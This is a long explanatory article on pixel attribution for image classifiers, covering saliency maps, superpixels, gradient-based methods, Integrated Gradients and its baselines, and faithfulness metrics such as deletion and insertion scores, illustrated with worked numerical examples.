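# Superpixel grouping and gradient-based pixel attribution for explaining image classifiers

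## What an attribution map is and how it is scored

An attribution method takes a trained image classifier, one picture and one class, and gives each part of the picture a number meant to measure how much that part contributed to the classifier's output for the class. A saliency map shows these numbers, called attributions, at their positions in the picture, usually as a coloured overlay. (In research on human vision, the same term means a map of where people look first.) People use saliency maps to find out whether a classifier relies on the object it should recognise or on something else in the frame, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute them.

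### Scores, probabilities and derivatives

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class. Many of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*), so they compute 1,000 scores for every picture.

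The raw score for a class $c$, written $S_c$, is its logit. It can take any value, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

An attribution map can explain either a class's logit or its softmax probability. With logits of 2 for wolf, 1 for husky and 0 for cat, the softmax gives wolf a probability of 0.67. Lowering the husky logit to −1 raises that probability to 0.84, although the wolf logit hasn't changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) prefers the logit because a class's probability can rise just from lowering the scores of other classes. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the probability instead, so two maps with the same name may explain different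 quantities.

If the classifier were linear, each logit would be a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight would show how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one picture it behaves almost linearly, and the weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the logit. The derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the change in the logit per unit change in the pixel value $x_i$, for a very small change with all other values fixed. If it equals 0.3, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. Painting the pixel black may not have a proportional effect, because the approximation holds only near the original picture.

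### What an attribution divides up

A derivative measures sensitivity, but many attribution methods aim to divide credit for the prediction among the input features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution method as a rule that takes the model $f$ and the input $x$ and returns numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, each giving one feature's share of the prediction. For a classifier with many classes, they take $f$ to be the logit of one class.

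Credit needs a point of comparison. The usual one is a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for missing information; a black picture, a blurred copy and the average of the training images are all in use. Some methods guarantee completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the wolf logit is 9 for the photograph and 1 for the black picture, completeness requires the attributions to sum to 8. It doesn't determine how that total is divided among the pixels, so a rule that assigned all 8 to one corner pixel would also satisfy it.

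Different rules produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey also caution against reading an attribution as a causal effect, since most methods compute associations relative to the chosen reference.

### Pixels and superpixels

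The designer of an attribution method must also choose what counts as a part of the image. The smallest choice is a single pixel. The main alternative is a superpixel, a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture that a segmentation algorithm treats as one unit. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) represents an image for its explanation method as a string of digits, each showing whether a superpixel is unchanged (1) or greyed out (0).

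Grouping pixels into superpixels greatly reduces the number of regions to test. For one of their tests, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, cut brain scans of 384 by 384 pixels into 70 superpixels of about 2,100 pixels each. Blanking out 70 regions one after another takes far less computation than doing the same for 147,456 pixels, and losing a single pixel seldom changes a prediction anyway. Grouping also makes explanations easier to read, because choosing pixels one by one can leave an explanation scattered over many fragments, while superpixels give connected regions (*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, 2025).

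Scoring whole segments lowers the map's resolution. If a segment's border cuts across the feature that the classifier used, a single score cannot be right for both the pixels in the segment that belong to the feature and those that don't. Some cues also have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain.

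### Three reasons to praise a map

Authors may praise a map for its faithfulness, stability or plausibility, and they do not always make clear which they mean. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility for language systems, and the distinction also applies to images. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. For an image, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region.

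An attribution map is stable if it stays much the same when someone retrains the network or alters the image in a way that should not matter. Gong and colleagues trained two networks on separate, equally large parts of ImageNet and found that pixel-level gradient maps of the same image differed markedly between them. They grant that this variation may matter less to someone debugging one particular network, who needs a map of that network, including its quirks. But someone trying to learn which features of an eye scan go with a disease needs a pattern that survives retraining. Stability alone does not make a map informative, since a method that always marked the centre of the image would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about any classifier.

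*There is More to Attention* (2025) scores maps on the same three criteria, but uses the term "correctness" for faithfulness. It tests plausibility by comparing the maps with mouse-pointing records, which stand in for human gaze.

An attribution map can be faithful to the classifier and still look wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. A faithful map of the "wolf" prediction for a husky in snow therefore marks the snow and leaves the dog dark. Most viewers would call that a bad explanation and prefer a map that highlighted the muzzle and ears, but such a map would hide the classifier's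 reliance on the background, which it is supposed to expose.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model works and can only judge whether the explanation is plausible. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* notes that an ordinary trained network has no correct map to check against, so researchers have to test every method's faithfulness indirectly, by changing the picture and observing how the output changes.

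### Deletion and insertion scores

The most common such test removes pixels in the order that the map ranks them. Samek and colleagues published a removal curve in 2016, but the versions now in general use come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a few at a time, and reruns the classifier after each step to record the probability of the class, until the whole image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map ranks highest the pixels that the classifier depends on, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small. The insertion test starts with an emptied image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a large area is better.

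An invented example shows the arithmetic. The classifier that relies on snow labels a picture of a husky in snow "wolf" with probability 0.90. Map A ranks the snow first, and Map B ranks the dog first. Each of the five steps changes a fifth of the pixels, and the insertion test starts from a black image.

| Probability of "wolf" after changing | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
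| Deletion, Map A (snow) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Deletion, Map B (dog) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Insertion, Map A (snow) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Insertion, Map B (dog) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Each area is the step width, 0.2, times the sum of the six probabilities, with the first and last halved. For Map A under deletion, that is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.26. Map A has the better value on both scores, although it is the map that looks wrong.

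Petsiuk and colleagues chose different fills for the two tests. For insertion they start from a heavily blurred copy, because a patch pasted onto a plain canvas adds its own shape, and an oval patch may look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion they use a constant value, since a good classifier can often guess a small blurred area from its surroundings. The fill can affect the score a lot. A blurred snowfield is still pale, so the snow classifier would probably give "wolf" a high probability before the insertion test restored any pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the fill, the size of the removed pieces and the choice of class among the settings that can affect such scores.

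On ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, a standard network, Petsiuk and colleagues reported deletion scores of 0.108 for their method, RISE, 0.122 for LIME (the method of Ribeiro and colleagues) and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. The insertion scores were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677, respectively. Claimed improvements are typically a few hundredths. A score also means little by itself, because the curve depends on the classifier's initial confidence. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, addresses this by removing pixels once from most to least salient and once in reverse, then comparing the drops in the classifier's score, so that an uninformative map scores zero.

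### Localisation scores

An older habit is to compare the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. Several scores do this:

- The pointing game counts a hit when the map's highest point falls inside the human-drawn region, and reports hits divided by hits plus misses.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total attribution that lies inside the region.
- Intersection over union first turns the map into a yes-or-no mask by means of a threshold. It then divides the area common to mask and region by the area that the two cover together.
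- The Dice coefficient uses the same mask and divides twice the common area by the sum of the two areas.

Suppose the mask covers 100 pixels, the drawn region covers 150, and they share 75. Intersection over union is then 75/175, or 0.43, and Dice is 150/250, or 0.60.

All of these measure how well a map agrees with a person's idea of where the evidence should be. In the husky photograph, Map A would fail the pointing game. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road helped to produce the label "car", a map that marks the road is right, but it scores lower because the road is outside the box around the car. A low localisation score can therefore come from a poor map or from a classifier that uses the background, and the cause cannot be determined from the score alone.

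Akter and colleagues' results on brain tumours show this ambiguity. Their networks identified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, yet the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. The maps may still have been accurate, because earlier work had shown that parts of the scan outside the tumour are enough to predict its type in this dataset. Akter and colleagues also compared ordinary training with a method that trains a network to give consistent maps for flipped or cropped versions of a scan. With the second method, the pointing game score across all tumour types rose from 27% to 36% and relevance mass accuracy rose from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. These results show that localisation can improve clearly without a clear gain in faithfulness. They don't prove that faithfulness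 fell, because the changes in insertion and deletion scores are smaller than, or close to, the variation among the five test groups, and the two sets of maps come from different networks.

The two kinds of score are related but can disagree. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting the regions that people had marked lowered the classifier's scores much more than deleting random regions of equal area. But deleting the whole picture could lower the classifier's scores further, even though a mask of the whole picture agrees poorly with the outlines people draw.

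### From gradient maps to ranked regions

Simonyan and colleagues published some of the earliest gradient maps for deep image classifiers in 2013. They expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and used the maps for localisation from the start, entering boxes derived from them in that year's ImageNet localisation contest. DeconvNet, which they discuss as earlier work, also dates from 2013, and layer-wise relevance propagation dates from 2015. Both methods use special rules to carry a signal back through the network. LIME introduced superpixels to the field in 2016. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM followed in 2017, RISE in 2018, and XRAI, which scores regions from pixel attributions, in 2019. In 2024 Gong and colleagues combined gradient maps with superpixels by averaging the gradients within each superpixel.

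Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PhaseWin to speed up a search over image regions. The search looks for an order in which adding the regions one by one restores the classifier's output as early as possible, which is almost the definition of a good insertion score. Gu and colleagues report that PhaseWin beats gradient maps on insertion. This shows that the search works, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score would be for a method that wasn't designed to optimize insertion.

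## The gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel

The simplest pixel attribution method displays the derivatives themselves. Simonyan and colleagues compute the map in four steps:

1. Run the picture through the trained network (the forward pass) and store what each layer computes.
2. Choose a class, usually the one with the highest score, and take its logit $S_c$.
3. Run one backward pass from this logit to the input, with the network's weights fixed. The result is one derivative for each colour value of each pixel.
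4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three derivatives, ignoring their signs.

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, with $k$ running over red, green and blue, the map is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies the incoming derivatives by its weights. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$, passes a derivative on if $z$ was positive and blocks it otherwise. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, so it returns the derivative only to the position that held that value. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that covering parts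 of the picture one after another can take hours for a single image.

The result depends on how a pixel's three derivatives are combined into one value. If they are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, the largest magnitude is 0.5, but the sum is zero. Dropping the signs also removes the distinction between pixels that raise the score when brightened and pixels that lower it.

Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a large derivative to mean that a small change to the pixel would affect the score a lot. For their entry in the 2013 localisation contest, they sampled the object's colours from the top 5% of pixels in each map and the background's from the bottom 30%. A colour segmentation algorithm then used these samples to outline the object. They added this step because the map might cover only the object's most distinctive part. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This is a respectable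 result for a network trained only on class labels, without bounding boxes, but it depended on both the map and the segmentation.

### Gradient times input

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied each derivative by the pixel value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. The product is a first-order estimate of how much the score would drop if the pixel were zero. A linear model with four grey pixels and the score $S = 0.5 + x_1 + 4x_2 - 2x_3 + 3x_4$ shows the difference between the derivative and the product.

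| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Gradient map | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The score is 0.8 for this picture and 0.5 for an all-zero picture. The last column adds up to the difference, 0.3, so gradient times input satisfies completeness here. The gradient map doesn't, and it ranks pixel 1 last although that pixel adds the most to the score. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, meaning that it describes the effect of tiny changes to the picture. They call gradient times input a global attribution, since it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline.

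Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. This baseline is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formula. With this baseline, a pixel whose value is zero receives no attribution, however sensitive the model is to it. If zero means black, a black cat's fur receives no attribution. If the network's inputs are centred on the training average, pixels of average colour receive none.

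Gradient times input usually looks sharper than the plain gradient, but Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from multiplying by the image.

### Saturation

Both methods use the gradient at the input image, which can be close to zero even for a feature that strongly affects the output. Take $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, where $x$ is the strength of some feature. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the derivative, $5e^{-5x}$, falls from 5 to 0.034. Gradient times input at $x = 1$ is therefore also 0.034, about 3% of the rise it should account for.

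Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje give an example of a function that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both inputs equal 1, both derivatives are zero, so multiplying each derivative by its input also gives zero. An image classifier might treat a cat's two ears this way if either ear were enough for full confidence. Removing one ear at a time also fails to show that the ears contribute, because the output stays at 1 until both are gone. The derivatives correctly measure sensitivity, since a small change to either ear has no effect, but they are misleading if read as the ears' contributions.

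### Jumps and shattered gradients

The slope can also change abruptly. In the same 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU that outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$. Just below $x = 10$, gradient times input is 0. Just above, it is slightly more than 10, although the output has barely left zero. (The rest of the sum, −10, goes to the constant inside the unit, which has no place on the map.)

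A network of ReLUs contains many such corners. It is linear within small regions of the space of possible pictures, and its gradient jumps at every border between them. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with random weights, one input number, one output number and 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient wandered like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise.

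They also proved that in a plain network with suitably scaled random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit studied and the output. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. It falls far more slowly in residual networks (ResNets), where extra connections carry signals past some of the layers. For one 100-layer design, the predicted correlation is 0.7.

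These results compare one gradient at different inputs, whereas a noisy saliency map has different gradients at neighbouring pixels of one input. The two are connected if moving the whole picture one pixel to the left doesn't change the network's score. The map then moves with the picture, so each position now has the value that belonged to its right-hand neighbour. Two neighbouring values in one map are therefore the values at a single position for two slightly different inputs. If gradients at such inputs are nearly unrelated, neighbouring pixels will get nearly unrelated values.

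This only partly explains the speckle in real maps. Real networks are only approximately invariant to shifts, and a picture moved by one pixel resembles the original much more than the theorem's typical pairs resemble each other. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed untrained networks and expected shattering to decrease during training. Some shattering may well remain, since Ancona and colleagues found that maps from several gradient-based methods on a trained network varied more from place to place than maps made by covering patches. The usual remedy, covered in a later section, is to average gradients along a path or over noisy copies of the picture.

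### Competition in the softmax

The choice of output in step 2 causes a different kind of error. Suppose a picture shows a dog and a cat, and someone wants a map for "cat". The derivative of the softmax probability contains the logits of all classes:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

In an invented two-class example, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.2 to cat and 0.8 to dog. One pixel on the cat affects only the cat logit, and one pixel on the dog affects only the dog logit.

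| | Derivative of cat logit | Derivative of dog logit | Derivative of cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel on the cat | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Pixel on the dog | 0 | 2 | −0.32 |

Without the signs of the derivatives, the dog pixel is twice as bright as the cat pixel in a map for "cat". The dog pixel's derivative is correct, because weakening the evidence for "dog" does raise the probability of "cat". If the map uses the derivative of the cat logit instead of the probability, the dog pixel's value is zero.

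The softmax also saturates. When the network is nearly certain, the probability can hardly change, so all its derivatives shrink. This was one reason Shrikumar and colleagues explained the logit rather than the probability in 2016.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The logit has a weakness of its own. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a network with logits $S_k(x)$ and add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to all of them. The softmax cancels it:

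$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g} e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. If $g$ is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel will probably dominate the gradient map for every class, even though adding $g$ changes no prediction. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore have different gradient maps for the same logit.

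Shrikumar and colleagues described a special case in 2016: a unit that feeds all the logits with equal weight has no effect after the softmax. They proposed subtracting from each final-layer weight its average over the classes, which is equivalent to explaining $S_c$ minus the mean of all logits. Any shared $g$ cancels, but this restores only weak competition between classes. With 1,000 classes, if the dog pixel above affected only the dog logit, its value in the cat map would be −0.002. Explaining the cat logit minus the dog logit also cancels $g$, and it suits someone who wants to know why the network preferred one animal to the other. Dog pixels are bright in that map because they affect the difference between the two logits.

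Going back to probabilities does not fully solve the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid oscillation to the training loss, which depends only on the probability of the true class, can change the loss's gradients drastically while hardly changing its value. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey described it as well documented that deliberate manipulation can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction.

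Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why gradients look meaningful even though ordinary training doesn't add such functions on purpose. They suggest that a logit also works as a rough model of what pictures of the class look like. Its gradient would then show how to make the picture more typical of the class, rather than what separates the class from others. To test this, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra terms that improved or worsened this implicit model. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from the networks that had a better implicit model. Improving the implicit model also lowered the networks' classification accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% with one of the added terms.

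In a second version of the test, they used the maps from all the networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The maps from the improved networks did better than the ordinary network's own. This fits their hypothesis, but it casts doubt on the test as a measure of faithfulness, because a map computed from one network should not explain another network better than that network's own map does.

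### Whether large gradients mark the features a network uses

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient maps on networks trained in the usual way. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the logit's gradient and made two new datasets. One kept only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and set the rest to zero, and the other kept only the bottom $k$ per cent. They trained a fresh network of the same design on each dataset and subtracted the accuracies:

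$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

The difference is positive if large gradients mark useful pixels, and it is zero on average for a random ranking. Retraining adapts the new network to images with many missing pixels, which would otherwise cause errors.

For simple fully connected networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on small pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest.

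Shah and colleagues repeated the test on networks with adversarial training, which uses training images altered slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible. The differences were positive on all four datasets and grew with the strength of the alterations. For three other convolutional designs at $k$ = 20%, the differences were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with ordinary training and roughly 15 with adversarial training.

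The test assumes that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. They therefore also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the useful pixels are known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and one with a fixed pattern that carries no information. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. The gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

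When the digit was always in the top block, the maps of ordinary networks also marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients "leak" features from other images, meaning that a map also marks places where the evidence would be in a different picture. For a simplified version of the data, they proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can classify every example correctly and still have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might appear. Drawing a digit over the empty pattern would change the score, so the map again measures sensitivity correctly, though it looks like a wrong attribution.

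The leak also affects five other methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and covering patches of the image, all of which marked the empty block in ordinary networks but not in adversarially trained ones. It is less clear why adversarial training helps. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that it shifts gradients towards the directions in which realistic images vary, but Shah and colleagues object that the supporting example had only two dimensions and may not carry over to more. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and it can't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, because the clearer map would explain a different network.

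## Averaging gradients along a path or over noisy copies

The gradient at a single image can be nearly zero for a feature that matters, because the classifier's score has saturated. It can also change sharply between images that look identical. Averaging gradients over many images is meant to reduce both problems. Integrated Gradients averages over images on a path between a baseline and the original image, while SmoothGrad averages over copies of the original with random noise added.

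### Integrated Gradients

With a black baseline, the path is a fade-in: the photograph starts black and every pixel brightens in proportion until it reaches its final value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient over this fade-in and multiply each pixel's average by the distance the pixel has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

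Here $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the baseline, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the photograph, and $F$ is the network's output for the class. For ImageNet photographs, they used the softmax probability of the top class as $F$. If the baseline were all zeros and the average contained only the gradient at the photograph, the formula would reduce to gradient times input.

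Completeness follows from two facts of calculus. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the output at position $\alpha$ on the path. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of all the attributions on the right. The corners in a ReLU network don't affect this result if the path merely crosses them.

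A computer has to replace the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. For the saturating function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, the exact attribution between 0 and 1 is 0.993. With four steps, the answer depends heavily on where in each step the gradient is taken:

| Position in each step | Gradients at the four positions | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 2.68, 0.77, 0.22, 0.06 | 0.93 |
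| Right end | 1.43, 0.41, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.50 |

The right-end sum misses the steep start of the curve. It needs 50 steps to come within 5% of the exact value, while the midpoint sum needs five. Sundararajan and colleagues' published formula uses right ends. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, and they recommend comparing the total attribution with $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding steps if the two don't match. This check takes little computation and is worth making, but it can miss errors that cancel, as when one pixel's value is too high and another's is too low.

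### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method mainly by axioms. They argue that experiments on maps cannot separate a badly behaved attribution method from a badly behaved network, or from the odd effects of feeding a network damaged pictures. Besides completeness, their axioms in plain words are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the picture and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
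- **Dummy.** A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their layers are built.
- **Linearity.** The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the picture and the baseline, get equal attributions.

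The plain gradient violates sensitivity wherever the function has saturated. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because of completeness, which means that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature gets the whole difference in output.

Any smooth path between the baseline and the picture gives a complete method. Sundararajan and colleagues say a theorem from the economics of cost sharing implies that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom together. They also give a proof that the straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry for every function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, presents four sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients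 within a class of attribution methods.

A uniqueness proof, even if sound, doesn't settle which axioms to adopt. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the features on one at a time, assigns each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The symmetry axiom also ignores where two pixels lie in the picture, and Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, consider it sensible only for inputs without geometry, such as text.

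### What each baseline assumes

The axioms hold for any baseline, so they can't be used to choose one. The choice matters a lot because, as with gradient times input, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives exactly zero attribution to any pixel that equals the baseline. In an example from *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), the map for a black beetle on a bright background, computed with a black baseline, marks the background and leaves the middle of the beetle blank.

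Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a near-zero output for the class, but warn that this isn't enough. Someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the map for an elephant would include traces of the microscope. They want a baseline with no signal at all, and consider both a black image and noise suitable.

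| Baseline | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Darkness contains no evidence | Black pixels get zero and dark pixels get little weight |
| Black and white, averaged | Evidence may be lighter or darker than its replacement | Opposite contributions can cancel for mid-grey pixels |
| Random noise | Noise contains no object | Maps change from run to run, and the noise can add patterns |
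| Blurred copy | Evidence lies in edges and texture | Flat areas of colour hardly change, so they get little or nothing |

Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019) average attributions over a black and a white baseline. They argue that this gives all pixels an equal chance of contributing, because a pixel's distances from the two baselines always add up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But attributions have signs, so those from the two baselines can cancel. In a linear model where a pixel has value $x$ and weight $w$, the black baseline gives it an attribution of $wx$ and the white baseline gives it $w(x - 1)$. The average is $w(x - 0.5)$, the same as for a single mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero attribution, as black pixels do with a black baseline. A deep network has different gradients along the two paths, so the cancellation need not be exact.

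Random baselines avoid a fixed blind spot, but each pixel's weight then depends on how close the noise is to that pixel's value. Averaging over several noise images reduces this effect but takes more computation. Xu and colleagues object that noise can also add features as the picture fades in. In the maps they show for a starfish and a fur coat, some marks fall outside the relevant areas.

A blurred image keeps the broad colours of the original, so it is a poor baseline for a classifier that relies on them, such as one that responds to pale snow. Xu and colleagues illustrate these biases with a photograph of a baboon. Integrated Gradients marks the pink face and rump when the baseline is a grey-scale copy of the photograph, and light areas when the baseline is black. Their own blur-based method marks the outline of the head and limbs. All three maps can be correct, because each shows how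 the network uses a different kind of information.

Scores do not settle the choice of baseline either. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well each map separates pixels inside a human-drawn region from pixels outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet photographs, the score was 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with black and white baselines, and 0.689 with two random baselines. On retina photographs of patients examined for diabetic eye disease, the order reversed, with scores of 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791 respectively. The score measures localisation, so even a baseline that scored best on both datasets might not have been the most faithful to the model.

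Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline and the path as part of an attribution's meaning, and ask authors to report both with every map. Without them, a reader of the beetle map can't tell whether the beetle's pixels have low attribution because the network didn't use them or because of the attribution method.

### Two pixels at a peak

An attribution map can be wrong even when the baseline is reasonable. In 2019 Kapishnikov and colleagues tested attribution methods on an artificial classifier with only two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255. The output is 1 when both pixels equal 127 and a random number between 0 and 0.5 at every other point of a 20-by-20 grid, with smooth interpolation between points. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, because moving either one away from 127 makes the output drop sharply.

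The gradient is zero at the top of a smooth peak, so the gradient map and gradient times input assign zero to both pixels. Integrated Gradients can't assign zero to both, because completeness requires the two attributions to sum to at least 0.5. But it can assign the whole sum to one pixel and zero to the other.

Suppose, for example, that the output is 0.2 at the black baseline. On the first part of the path, brightening pixel 1 lowers the output and brightening pixel 2 raises it by the same amount, so the output stays at 0.2 while pixel 1 accumulates −0.4 and pixel 2 accumulates +0.4. The output then rises from 0.2 to 1, with both pixels contributing equally.

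| | Flat stretch far from the peak | Climb to the peak | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The total is right, and pixel 1 still gets zero. Changing the random values far from the peak would change the split, even though the function near the photograph would stay the same. Kapishnikov and colleagues call this a failure because they expect the function's far-away behaviour not to affect the attribution. They suggest that, in practice, such differences could come from the initial random weights used in training.

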